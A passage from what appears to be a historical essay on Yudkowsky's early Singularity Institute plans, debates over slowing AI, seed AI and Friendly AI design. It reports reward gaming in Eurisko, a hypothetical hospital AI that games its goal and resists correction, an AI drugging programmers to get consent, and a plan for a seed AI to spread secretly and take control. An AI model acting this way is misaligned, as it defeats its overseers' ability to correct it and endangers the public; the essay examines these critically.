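Yudkowsky also wanted to move quickly because people are dying now, a reason that would apply even if nobody ever invented another weapon. In the *Principles*, he hoped that the Singularity would bring every human being endless life and growth. If so, more people die for every day it is delayed.

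But even by this argument, a delay could save lives overall. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would die during a one-year delay, or roughly 0.9% of the six billion people alive in 2000. Suppose that a good superintelligence would save everyone still alive and a bad one would kill everyone. A one-year delay would then save more lives than were lost while waiting if it reduced the risk of a bad one by more than about 0.9 percentage points. For a ten-year delay, the figure is about nine points. Counting people not yet born would make waiting look much better.

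Yudkowsky's own priorities support the same conclusion. When he discussed surviving a nanowar in the *Plan*, he wrote that preserving the human species had to come before saving individuals, including himself. By that ranking, saving people who are dying now can justify hurrying only if hurrying doesn't add much to the risk of extinction.

While Yudkowsky still expected an intelligent AI to be good, he saw almost no risk from AI that a delay could reduce. Once he gave up that assumption, a delay could also save lives.

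## Why did they not try to stop or slow AI?

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to start a war that would destroy the world, yet he opposed banning or even regulating it. He also opposed restrictions on AI. In the *Principles*, he called this policy "Nonsuppression". He knew it looked odd, since delaying nanotechnology would have made his own plan much easier.

The policy came out of an argument on the Extropian list in September 1999. Edwin Evans suggested that governments might postpone a nanotechnological disaster by outlawing assemblers, or even the microscopes that researchers use to handle single atoms. He thought a ban could work because developing assemblers would take a lot of money and organisation, and he expected regulation to get harder the longer everyone waited. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Principle of Nonsuppression* by quoting the website of the Transtopians, a group that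 wanted people to watch AI research closely and curb it if necessary. The website's author, den Otter, hoped to become superintelligent by uploading.

Yudkowsky wrote that if the Transtopians succeeded in getting AI regulated, he might have "no choice but to push for regulations on nanotechnology", and both technologies would end up with criminals and renegade states. He was "still running the numbers" on whether to make Nonsuppression a principle, and by January he had made it one.

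### The arguments for leaving technology alone

Yudkowsky's practical argument was that banning a technology leaves its development to rogue states and terrorists instead of preventing it. He compared this with the Second World War, when refusing to develop nuclear weapons could have given victory to Hitler or, later, Stalin.

Yudkowsky made an exception for technologies that already exist, and was happy for governments to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. In a second post that September, he wrote that once Zyvex, a company working on assemblers, had succeeded, he would be "fully in favor of their immediately conquering the world" to keep anyone else from getting the technology. He thought somebody should have done the same with nuclear weapons.

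Den Otter told Yudkowsky the next day that this would probably have ended in a nuclear holocaust, because the United States wasn't far enough ahead of the Soviet Union. He didn't trust the United States with absolute power either. He also pointed out that nanotechnology and AI would be much harder to contain than nuclear weapons, so the best way to stop them spreading was to delay them for as long as possible. This is a good objection, because if nobody can contain a technology once it exists, then short of conquering the world, people who want it invented can do little to stop it spreading.

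In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky also described the dispute between the two camps as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by attacking, regardless of what the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. For every person who loved AI and feared nanotechnology, there was probably someone who felt the reverse. If they spent their time sabotaging each other, control of the future would pass to organisations that had thought about it less.

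Yudkowsky's principle works as a truce between transhumanists, but it gives no reason for restraint to somebody who fears both technologies, because that person has no favourite for the other side to attack. The principle also allowed people to suppress a project that deliberately moved against theirs. "Suppression" meant coercing or crushing a competitor, not converting one. Den Otter had suggested persuading individual scientists to abandon dangerous research, on the grounds that many of the people who built the atomic bomb regretted it afterwards. The principle allowed this as long as they used only persuasion.

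People still made a version of the truce argument two decades later. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) collected the reasons people worried about AI gave her for not trying to slow it down. One was that doing so would be "defecting" against AI researchers, many of whom were their friends. Grace, who has surveyed machine-learning researchers about the risks, replied that most of them presumably don't want to destroy the world either, and that they have no moral right to endanger it. She accepted that researchers might retaliate, but thought this called for caution and did not make it a betrayal to ask them to slow down.

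Yudkowsky's third worry was that fear of one technology would spread to others. His rule was "Don't drop a match in a fireworks factory". He argued that anyone who persuaded Congress to pass a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill", because a politician who looked into nanotechnology would soon read about AI and brain modification too. He may well have been right, but the broader bill would be a drawback only to people who wanted AI to go unregulated, and would be welcome to anyone who wanted to slow down all these technologies.

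The last argument was the ethical one that people are bad at predicting the future and shouldn't trust themselves to choose which technologies to forbid. Yudkowsky asked how he could know that nanotechnology research wasn't necessary for building the hardware for AI. He couldn't, but his own plan to hurry AI so that it arrived before nanotechnology also required knowing which technology should come first. A wrong guess would be worse under his plan, because a government can repeal a mistaken ban but nobody can undo a superintelligence.

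Yudkowsky added that delay would condemn people then alive to die of old age, and that long delays would require coercion, which would push the key research into secrecy. In the *Plan*, he told supporters to be ready to oppose any regulation of AI, evade it if it passed, and move the project to Australia or China if necessary.

### Bill Joy proposes giving it up

Three months after Yudkowsky published the *Principles*, Bill Joy argued for the opposite policy in his Wired article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000). Joy was much better known than Yudkowsky, having co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and worked on ideas that went into the programming language Java. He agreed with the founders about a surprising amount. He thought that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030 and assemblers within twenty years, and that either might end the human race.

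Joy was most afraid of things that copy themselves, which for him included engineered organisms, assemblers and robots. Governments had developed the major weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, but companies were developing these new technologies for profit. He considered two ways to survive these technologies without giving them up. People could leave Earth, but the danger might follow them, and most people would stay behind. Or they could build defences, such as the artificial immune system Drexler had proposed against runaway assemblers. Joy thought such a system might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect.

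Bill Joy saw only one realistic choice, "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons on its own and without conditions. Creating such weapons took enormous effort, but rogue nations and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the country was safer if it never developed them.

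Joy knew this would be harder for robots than for germs. In Wired he called for inspections similar to those for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to reveal some secrets. Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and did not say how to overcome it.

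Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had helped to alarm Joy, answered him that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that the technologies were inevitable and that people should rely on ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Yudkowsky agreed with Kurzweil about relinquishment, but didn't want government oversight either.

### Three policies in 2001

The last main part of *Creating Friendly AI* is an essay on policy. In its headings, Yudkowsky marked regulation and relinquishment with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus sign.

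Joy kept writing that "we" must relinquish these technologies. Yudkowsky objected to the "we", replying that if humanity were united enough to do that, it could more easily end world hunger or turn every country into a liberal democracy. He thought that, at most, the United States and most other nations might adopt a policy against AI. Meanwhile computers would keep improving, which would bring AI within reach of countries that ignored the policy, then of smaller groups, and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement". He wanted anyone who claimed to be able to halt progress in computing to abolish nuclear weapons first, as a test case.

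He called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic" technologies, meaning that it matters if anybody develops them even once. Opponents of human cloning or genetically modified food, by contrast, can succeed by keeping the technology rare, and he thought a strong enough backlash might do that to cloning. This is his best argument against relinquishment, because it explains why a ban that works well on most technologies might fail with AI.

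He also thought that frightened people choose badly. His example was a choice between a 20% risk of human extinction and a plan with a supposed 5% chance of avoiding all risk, but a 95% chance of leaving a 90% risk. The plan has an overall extinction risk of about 86%, yet he expected it to appeal to people who couldn't accept any risk.

The example's conclusion depends on how much harm a failed attempt does. With his figures, relinquishment would need about a 78% chance of success to be the better choice. If a failed attempt raised the risk from 20% to only 25%, a chance of just over 20% would be enough. Yudkowsky argued that a ban would do harm by stopping researchers from sharing ideas about Friendly AI and giving an advantage to groups that cared less about safety, but he had no estimate of how large that harm would be.

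His argument about hardware was more original. More computing power makes it easier to build an AI, because brute force can make up for a lack of understanding, but it doesn't obviously help anyone work out how to give the AI good goals. So the longer people wait, the less clever someone has to be to build an AI, while making it Friendly stays as hard as ever. He thought that with enough computing power, somebody might even create an AI by accident.

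That is a reason not to delay Friendly AI while hardware improves, but it is an equally good reason to slow the hardware down. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had instead wanted to keep Moore's Law (the steady improvement in computer chips) going and to encourage software that needed enormous machines. In 2001 he still opposed slowing computing relative to other technologies, because that would also slow AI in its race against nanotechnology. Without that race, faster computers would look like a bad idea by his own analysis.

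The argument also depends on safety researchers learning nothing useful while they wait. The intelligence needed to invent a theory of Friendliness may stay constant, but a later researcher can build on earlier findings. Yudkowsky said in the same document that he expected to improve his theory with time and experience.

Yudkowsky argued that legislators regulating AI would adopt the wrong theory of safety. Every proposal he had heard involved some "unbreakable" restraint, like the laws Isaac Asimov invented for the robots in his stories. He thought these proposals came from imagining the AI as a rebellious human, and that Congress would mistake the important parts of a good design for loopholes.

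Even a correct theory would be hard to enforce. He compared enforcing one to requiring programmers by law to write modular code (code divided into independent parts). Such a law could force a programmer who doesn't understand modularity to write code that looks modular, but it probably wouldn't be. Similarly, an inspector would have trouble telling a Friendly AI from one that only had the right features on paper.

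He also did not trust a board of distinguished scientists. A board does some good if one of the leading projects is less competent than the board, but it also imposes its ideas on the better projects. He preferred to rely on the most intelligent researchers being furthest ahead. This was optimistic, since someone can be brilliant at building an AI and careless about what it does. He conceded that the lead might eventually go to whoever had the most money.

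These are mostly objections to laws about *how* to build an AI. To enforce a law against building one at all, an inspector wouldn't need to understand the AI's goals, only to find out whether it exists or whether somebody is trying to make it. That may also be very difficult, but for different reasons, and the comparison with modular code doesn't apply.

Selective support meant speeding up the technology you prefer. The institute did this by working on Friendly AI, publishing its theory and trying to persuade other projects to adopt it. Yudkowsky thought this would usually work better than trying to stop a technology, because it would help even if few people joined in.

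The three policies need very different amounts of cooperation. Relinquishing a catalytic technology requires nearly everyone to cooperate, because one defector can ruin the effort. Regulation requires a majority in a legislature, and probably in several. Selective support requires only one group with money and talent. That was an enormous advantage for a charity with a handful of people, and it is easy to see why Yudkowsky preferred this policy.

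Not needing anyone's permission is less of an advantage for everyone else. A group that can build an AI without permission can also build a bad one, while sincerely believing that it is selectively supporting the good kind. Yudkowsky partly answered this by predicting that making an AI Friendly would take less than a tenth of the programming hours needed for the rest of it, so careful projects wouldn't fall far behind careless ones. If safety took much more work than that, careful projects would fall too far behind and the policy would stop working.

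He did write that an advocacy group would do less damage than the others if it understood the psychology of AI and warned only about realistic dangers. His institute now campaigns for a worldwide halt, but at the time he thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that such a group would exist.

### Have people held technologies back before?

Yudkowsky and Joy argued from history but examined few cases. Grace examined many and concluded that restraint is common. Her list of technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons includes nuclear power, geoengineering, gene drives and much medical research. She says American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

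The strep vaccine is a strange example to use in an argument for restraint, and Grace doesn't claim that all these delays were wise. The case shows that governments will block something valuable for decades even while people are dying. It also supports Yudkowsky's complaint that delay kills people.

Genetic engineering is a better example for Joy. In the 1970s, the scientists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms organised a moratorium on their own work, then replaced it with guidelines that still prohibited certain experiments. If Yudkowsky's arguments were right, less scrupulous people would have taken over the research, or fear would have spread until Congress banned the whole field. But the researchers continued in the open, and Joy reports in Wired that by the time he was writing, American regulators had approved about fifty genetically engineered crops and more than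 half of the world's soybeans contained genes from other forms of life. This is good evidence that scientists can slow down without losing control of their field, though these scientists never tried to stop for good.

Human cloning comes closer to a lasting halt. Grace notes that countries with very different cultures barely pursue it, even though they never explicitly coordinated. She thinks that cloning and genetically modifying people would make a country more competitive. If she is right, this is a striking exception to Vinge's claim that competition drives technology forward. I doubt cloning is that useful, because a cloned genius would still take twenty years to grow up and governments have easier ways to find clever people.

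The one famous case of someone altering babies' genes supports both sides. A scientist in China did it, so "someone will" turned out to be true, but China then imprisoned him. This counts as a success for human genetics because a few modified babies don't change the world, whereas with a catalytic technology the punishment would have come too late.

Joy used biological weapons as an example, but the record is worse than he suggested. The United States gave them up, and a 1972 treaty banned them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years, which is almost exactly what Yudkowsky would have predicted. But his argument also implies that the United States should have kept developing them, and it is hard to see what it would have gained, since American biological weapons wouldn't have protected anybody from Soviet ones. Giving up a weapon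 alone can make sense even if a rival cheats, provided that having the weapon is no defence.

Nuclear weapons are the best example of Yudkowsky's distinction between invention and spread. Nobody prevented their invention. The United States proposed a plan for international control to the United Nations in 1946, but it never passed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had hydrogen bombs. Grace counts the later effort to limit the number of nuclear powers as impressive coordination, and Yudkowsky also supported it.

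The bomb's history is also a warning to anyone who builds something dangerous in order to be first. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the American project because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb. As Joy recounts in Wired, some of the physicists thought about stopping after Germany surrendered, but Oppenheimer argued for continuing, and they tested the first bomb that summer. Joy suspected that the project had built up too much momentum to stop, even though the rival who had justified it was gone.

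People probably hold back from building technologies more often than the historical record shows, because a weapon that nobody built leaves less evidence. But some abandoned technologies may not have been worth much, a reservation Grace herself makes about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

### Why AI may be harder to stop

Even if people can restrain other technologies, AI is difficult to restrain for several reasons, some of which Joy listed in Wired. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which somebody has to mine and refine, and a nuclear test leaves radioactivity that other countries can measure. People can copy ideas freely, without mining anything. The new technologies also have no clear line between military and commercial work, so an inspector can't just look for a weapons laboratory.

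The historical cases look less encouraging given Yudkowsky's point about catalytic technologies. Most of them show that people can delay a technology or keep it rare, but preventing superintelligence forever would require stopping every group on Earth from building it even once. No case from the last hundred years covers enough time to show that this is possible.

But people might only need a delay. Grace suspects that those who worry about AI tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited, so they count a halt that can't last forever as no halt at all. If governments could, for example, stop everyone from building AI for thirty years before Yudkowsky's lone hacker succeeded, researchers would have those thirty years to work on safety.

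She also thinks that the economic pressure to develop technology is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Yudkowsky had joked in the *Principles* that if the enemies of technology had their way, penicillin would still be waiting for regulators to approve it, but they did not cause this eleven-year delay.

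Whether a rogue state would rush to build a dangerous AI depends on what it expects to happen. Grace shows this with a simple game in which two countries each have ten units of wealth and building an AI costs one unit. If only one country builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything and a 50% chance that the builder takes the other country's ten units. These gains and losses cancel out on average, leaving the builder one unit poorer, so a country should hold back if its rival does.

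If *p* is the chance of disaster, a country that builds alone can expect to gain 9 − 20*p* units, so building is worthwhile only if *p* is below 45%. Grace made up the numbers, and counting extinction as a loss of only ten units strongly favors building. With a loss of 100 units instead, the expected gain is 9 − 110*p*, and building is worthwhile only if *p* is below about 8%. The typical machine-learning researcher in her survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. Because that range includes 8%, a selfish but well-informed dictator might reasonably decide either way.

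Real dictators may be badly informed or may not care what happens to everyone else, but Yudkowsky's argument about rogue states holds only if one such dictator can also build a superintelligence. Grace therefore puts a lot of weight on telling people about the danger, which is far easier than setting up a world government. She also suggests that governments could limit the production and sale of computing hardware. That would give inspectors something physical to look for, as they have with uranium, and address Yudkowsky's worry that better computers would put AI within everybody's reach.

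Restraint is also compatible with technical work on safety. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports a significant effort to limit AI's capabilities, but disagrees with campaigners who would give up on making AI safe and work almost entirely on restraint. In 2001, Yudkowsky treated the two as conflicting because he thought any campaign against AI would make it harder to spread the theory of Friendly AI.

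### How much of this was a dislike of regulation?

Yudkowsky opposed bans before he had developed his arguments against them. In the *Principles*, he traced the Singularitarians' ancestry through transhumanist anarchocapitalism and libertarian science fiction back to science and engineering, and wrote that "we all tend to feel very strongly" about attempts to suppress technology. His signature on posts to the Extropian list that September included the words "Voting for Libertarians". He knew that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument", and went on to give the arguments above.

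He was much more willing to look for hidden motives in his opponents. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky attributed the appeal of relinquishment to a "will to meddle" and a tendency to flinch from unpleasant possibilities. He may have been partly right, but his own side had temptations too. Grace has come across several: hoping to live long enough to reach utopia, hating to sound like a Luddite, and finding the problem of building a mind too interesting to leave alone. Yudkowsky had written openly about wanting his grandparents to live until the Singularity, and he spent several pages of the *Principles* on how wonderful it might be.

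Grace's main complaint is that people who worried about AI eagerly took on absurdly difficult technical problems but gave up on slowing AI down as soon as they saw that it would be difficult. Yudkowsky applied this double standard in 2001. He told anyone who hoped to halt progress in computing to stop nuclear weapons first, but he did not set the institute a comparable test before it tried to build a superintelligence.

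## What did they plan to build, and why did they expect it to be benevolent?

Yudkowsky worked out his technical plan backwards. He started by designing the finished product, a self-improving mind. *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) called this design a "fairly massive tome" when it was about half done. Yudkowsky then looked for software that would make such a mind easier to build, until he reached something that two programmers could start on. The *Plan* dates the breakthrough to the early hours of 28 April 1999, when he realised that a new programming language could lead to a program that improves its own code, and from there to the Singularity.

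### Flare, Aicore and an industry

The new language was called Flare. Its programs and data would use XML, a text format that lets people label any piece of data. Yudkowsky thought people reason by noting facts about things. He therefore expected a language that let programmers annotate any piece of code to be closer to human thought and easier for an AI to understand. He had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no final design, and accused himself of "aggravated vaporware" for discussing it.

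Aicore was the AI itself, or at least a framework for one. It would supply general abilities such as planning and prediction, and other programmers would add "domdules" (domain modules) for particular subjects. If a company wanted help with its cash flow, for example, a programmer would write a module to represent the money coming in and going out and notice simple facts about it. It would also let the AI understand how those facts served a purpose, and invent a plan to meet a goal. An AI that had already learned to look for anomalies elsewhere would soon learn to look for them in the accounts.

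The most important subject was computer code. Much of the human brain is devoted to vision, but no part of it evolved for programming, so Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind person painting a picture pixel by pixel. An AI could have a "codic cortex" designed for programming. Its work on code would save companies money and give it practice in the skill it would later need to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky didn't want to sell the AI as a replacement for human experts, a promise he called "the shiny sparkly minefield of AI".

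The development would go roughly like this:

1. The institute releases a rough version of Flare and a first version of Aicore. Volunteers improve them, as they had improved the free operating system Linux.
2. The developers build Aicore into Flare, so that the language has some common sense. AIs around the world begin sharing what they learn.
3. The combined system becomes a "self-optimising compiler", which can translate any program into Flare and then into fast machine code. It can do the same to its own program.
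4. A third version of Aicore learns to connect its own modules and to understand parts of its own design.
5. The institute turns the best available version into a seed AI called Elisson and runs it on a supercomputer.

Yudkowsky guessed that Flare would be ready for release within a year and that Aicore would have a substantial number of users after four. That left six years for everything else before his 2010 target. He thought the project needed about $100,000 to get started and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years, with one developer working on Flare and himself on Aicore. Finishing before nanotechnology arrived might take between $100 million and $1 billion.

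The early stages are fairly concrete, and some of them would have been useful even if the rest had failed. But Yudkowsky admitted that the fourth stage might produce only a beautifully optimised program that couldn't do scientific research. The programmers would have to add the "spark of creativity" in the last stage, and he said much less about how they would do that. A successful industry would have given them more money and better tools, but they would still have had to work out what that spark was.

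### How a seed AI would improve itself

His model was Eurisko, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Eurisko worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". It could also apply heuristics to other heuristics, and so change how it searched for ideas. It designed computer circuits, as well as fleets that won a national tournament of a space-war game, although Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win.

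Yudkowsky called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI and the only real attempt anyone had made at designing a mind. He found this "oddly comforting", because it meant there was no long history of failure to worry about. But J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traced the idea back to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where researchers had proposed self-improvement as a topic for study, and wrote that attempts to build an AI that could learn and improve itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century. Sceptics had named the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Yudkowsky's count of one depends on excluding everyone whose theory of the mind he thought too simple.

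Eurisko was also an early example of how a self-modifying program can go wrong. It scored its heuristics by how much they contributed to useful discoveries, and Lenat found that one had earned a high score by putting its own name on discoveries made by other heuristics. The scoring system rewarded this behavior, even though it wasn't what Lenat wanted.

A seed AI would improve itself by proposing a change to its own code, testing the change and keeping it if it helped. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky discussed how it should divide its effort between thinking of changes and testing them. Suppose it has 1,000 units of computing power and needs 10 to test each change. It could spend 990 units thinking of one very good change, or 90 units on each of ten changes. It could also test 100 random changes with no thinking, which is roughly how evolution works.

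The best choice depends on how much the thinking helps. Ten independent attempts do better than a single careful attempt with a 50% chance of success if each has more than about a 6.7% chance. With 100 random changes, each needs only more than about a 0.7% chance. Yudkowsky expected random changes to be useful only to an "infant" AI that wasn't clever enough to do better. As the AI became more intelligent, its careful attempts would improve, and each success would make the next one easier.

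Yudkowsky therefore expected slow progress at first and a sudden jump near human intelligence. In the *Plan*, he argued that modern humans are better at programming than Neanderthals would have been, so an AI that reached our level should become much better at reprogramming itself. But humans have had roughly the same brains throughout the history of computing and still haven't worked out how to write a human-level mind in a few days. An AI that reached human intelligence would have the abilities of a human programmer, and whether that is enough for a sudden jump depends on how hard the next improvement is. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) later surveyed self-improving programs and analysed the limits that computation places on self-improvement.

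If Elisson showed enough promise, the institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, perhaps costing a couple of million dollars. Yudkowsky also wanted a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He expected a superintelligence to turn these into full molecular nanotechnology within a few days. Its assemblers would spread in secret until there were enough "tiny guardians" to disable the world's nuclear weapons and stop riots, and then the institute could tell everybody what had happened.

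Nobody outside the project would have had a chance to object before the AI took control. That would have required extraordinary trust in the machine, but the first plan had far more pages about software patents than about the machine's motives.

### A private team and its results

In 2000, Yudkowsky decided to rely on a private team, without the industry or the open-source volunteers. This was a big change of mind. He had argued in the *Plan* that a real mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, and that such a project would use up its resources on a few simple algorithms. He kept the old approach as a fallback in case seed AI turned out to be harder than he now hoped.

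His new confidence came from version 2 of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. In the announcement, the Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he said the paper explained how to build a general intelligence. He cut the estimated size of the project before anyone had tested this theory by building part of the AI.

Working in private also weakened a safeguard. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had described a nightmare in which the seed AI is ready to run and the institute's board loses its nerve, or insists on adding something like Asimov's laws. Because the code was going to be public, the engineers could have left and continued the work elsewhere. He also wanted the institute to publish its accounts and salaries, so that a new organisation could easily take over. Secret code would make it harder for the engineers to leave, and outsiders could not check what goals the engineers were giving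 the AI.

Yudkowsky didn't want outsiders to decide those goals. When he asked who should settle the deep questions about programming the last AI, he answered, "Well, me, of course," and then, more generally, whoever understood the AI best. He thought these were engineering questions and that a vote, even among Singularitarians, would only invite politicians and television commentators to interfere. But an engineer can know how to give a machine a goal without knowing which goal everyone else should have to live with.

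According to Timelines, the institute launched the Flare project in July 2001 under a programmer named Dmitriy Myshkin and cancelled it in 2003. The institute mostly produced writing. Besides *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky released version 2.2 of *Coding a Transhuman AI* in September 2000. In April 2002, he announced a draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which describes a mind as a series of layers, from code and the senses up through concepts and thoughts to deliberate reasoning. He argued that earlier AI projects had failed because they tried to get intelligence from just one layer.

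The staff stayed tiny. Timelines lists Christian Rovner as volunteer coordinator in September 2002. In April 2003, almost three years after the founding, Yudkowsky told supporters that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". It hired Tyler Emerson as executive director in March 2004, and Michael Anissimov became advocacy director a month later. The programmers were harder to find, and Yudkowsky hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality.

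There was little money for them in any case. The institute filed the short tax form for 2000, which was open only to charities with gross receipts below $100,000, so it took in less than the *Plan*'s starting budget in its first half-year. As late as the winter of 2005–06, its big fundraiser aimed to raise $100,000, which the investor Peter Thiel had promised to match. That was enough to pay a few people to think and write, but hardly enough for the industry described in the *Plan* or a large private team.

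The institute never built a seed AI, and neither did the other groups with the same goal at the time. An old AI Alignment Forum entry lists OpenCog and Adaptive AI among those groups and says that no seed AI was known to exist.

### Would a superintelligence be good anyway?

The *Plan* contains a few remarks about the AI's goals. Yudkowsky wanted the third version of Aicore to have a safe and fairly complete goal system, with almost all the precautions a real AI would need, but he didn't explain what the AI's ultimate goal should be. The programmers would try to explain "better thinking" to Elisson as a goal, meaning a better ability to represent, predict and manipulate reality. Once Elisson was intelligent enough, it would take over leadership of the project.

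This makes sense if you believe that a sufficiently intelligent mind will work out what is right and then do it. Yudkowsky gave his reasons for trusting intelligence in the "Intelligence" section of the *Principles*. A Neanderthal couldn't have followed a modern argument about ethics, and he thought he would have got everything wrong himself without what he had learned in the previous five years. He believed there were at least as many fundamental arguments left to discover. If so, humans are badly placed to tell a superintelligence what to value, and it would be safer to let it find out for itself.

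The argument is a good reason to be modest about our moral opinions, but it assumes the superintelligence is trying to answer the same question we are. Yudkowsky's own views changed because he cared about getting ethics right and kept looking for mistakes. A mind with some other aim could understand all our ethical arguments and use them only to predict how people will behave.

He also realised that a superintelligence might be ethical without being kind to human beings. In the revised *Principles*, he split his old belief in two. He wrote that it was "probably true" that superintelligent meant super-ethical, but "unknown" whether this meant kindness and love. Yudkowsky thought that all superintelligences might end up serving the same goals, and that human beings might have no place in them. They might then break us up for spare atoms, and he was willing to consider that they might be right.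 He suggested that if we became intelligent enough to understand the issues, "we would agree and commit suicide".

He called this outcome a "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction. He hoped for something much better, but refused to hope for a paradise that went against the ultimate good. This view was dangerous for somebody who planned to build the machine. If an AI killed everybody, anyone who held it could take that as evidence that killing everybody was right, so no result could show that the AI had gone wrong.

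In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI* described a superintelligence that Yudkowsky expected to be un-Friendly. He imagined copying an AI many times, changing the copies at random and keeping whichever ones played the best chess. With enough computing power, perhaps 10^25 operations per second, this might produce a superintelligence. But the selection would strip out every goal except winning at chess, because nothing else affected which copies survived. The AI would also have no instinct to reproduce or protect its own hardware, a point he made because people tend to assume that anything that evolves will end up like an animal.

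This example is hard to reconcile with the belief that intelligence brings goodness. If what a mind wants depends on how it is made, somebody has to make it the right way.

### Friendly AI as an engineering problem

In the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky quickly summarized Friendliness for human readers as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". "Involuntary" matters because his AI would mostly let the people concerned decide what is good. Death would be bad because people don't want to die, and someone who did want to die could probably do so.

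In the most extreme version, the "Sysop Scenario", a superintelligence would act as the operating system for all the matter in human space. Killing somebody without permission would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics. Yudkowsky didn't claim to know this would happen, but he thought it was a good test because a mind with that much power would need to be extremely trustworthy.

He compared the work to building a bridge. When you forecast a toll bridge's income, the cautious assumption is that few people will use it. When you design the bridge, it is that ten times as many will drive across as you expect, most of them in heavy lorries. He applied the same rule to AI:

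| A cautious forecaster assumes | A cautious designer assumes |
|---|---|
| The AI improves slowly and needs human help | It improves rapidly on its own |
| It takes months or years to surpass humans | It takes weeks or hours |
| It has to cooperate with people to survive | It has its own nanotechnology |
| Somebody can switch off a bad first version | The first version must make no irreversible mistake |
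| The programmers have understood the problem | They have made fundamental philosophical errors |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. The programmers must get the AI right the first time, and they will almost certainly get something wrong. Yudkowsky's solution was to divide the problem into three parts. "Content" is what the AI believes to be Friendly, "acquisition" is its ability to learn this, and "structure" is what makes it *want* to learn. If the structure was good, the AI would help fix the programmers' mistakes in the content. He thought writing long lists of rules for AIs was worse than useless without such a structure.

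So he still relied on the AI's intelligence to find out what was good. But since the *Plan*, he had stopped expecting it to look for the answer unless the programmers gave it a reason to.

#### An AI finds a mistake in its goal

Suppose a hospital wants an AI to reduce its patients' pain, but the programmers carelessly write the goal as reducing the number of complaints about pain. The AI works out that it could meet this goal by disconnecting the call buttons beside the beds.

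If the AI's only goal is to have fewer complaints, it will disconnect the buttons. It will also have a reason to stop the programmers from correcting the goal, because a corrected AI would reconnect the buttons and the complaints would start again. Even if it understands that the programmers were worried about pain, it will still pursue the goal they wrote.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its written goal as an approximation of a real goal outside itself, the one the programmers were trying to describe. He called this "external reference". The written goal would be evidence about the real one, and so would everything else the programmers said and did, including any later correction. An AI that wanted to satisfy the real goal should welcome correction, because correction would help it do that.

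An example with made-up numbers shows how this changes the decision. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that the programmers meant complaints, in which case disconnecting the buttons is worth 10 points. If they meant pain, disconnecting them is worth −100. The expected value is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100, or −89. If the AI asks the programmers first, it loses 1 point but disconnects the buttons only if that is what they meant. The expected value is then 0.1 × 10 − 1, or 0, so the AI should ask rather than disconnect them right away.

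With these figures, asking is the better choice unless the AI is more than 99% sure that the programmers meant complaints. But an AI that became too confident in the wrong interpretation would stop asking. It would also have to understand that an answer counts only if it comes from someone free to say no. Otherwise it could drug the programmers until they agreed with it.

#### Where did the goal come from?

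Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to check how it had acquired each goal, a feature he called "causal validity". The programmers' intention leads them to type some words, which the computer stores as a goal. If a typing error or a stray cosmic ray changes that goal, the new version doesn't reflect anything the programmers intended, and the AI should reject it even though it is now the AI's own goal. He thought Friendliness ought to survive radiation damage, half-finished changes to the code and any number of programming errors, since a goal system too fragile for that probably wouldn't survive the AI redesigning its own mind.

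A harder case is when the programmers write exactly what they mean and are wrong. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people argue bitterly about which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters insist on the right and the Sinisters on the left. Both started out wanting to prevent accidents but came to different conclusions about how. Even if a Sinister programs the traffic system, a Friendly AI should look for the reason behind the instruction, count the accidents, and direct cars to the right if that is safer.

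This works because the two parties agree about the purpose and disagree about a fact, which isn't the case in many moral disputes. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could also learn the standards people use to choose between moral beliefs, such as consistency, factual accuracy and a lack of obvious bias, and then use them to correct its makers' philosophy. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

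But the programmers also have to give the AI its standards for judging standards. If they make a mistake there, the AI may examine its goals, find that they pass all its tests, and carry on. Yudkowsky wrote that "any error, no matter how horrifying, is correctable" if the AI ends up with a complete and properly aimed ability to judge the causes of its goals, but this assumes that the programmers have already solved the hardest part.

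#### What if the AI goes wrong anyway?

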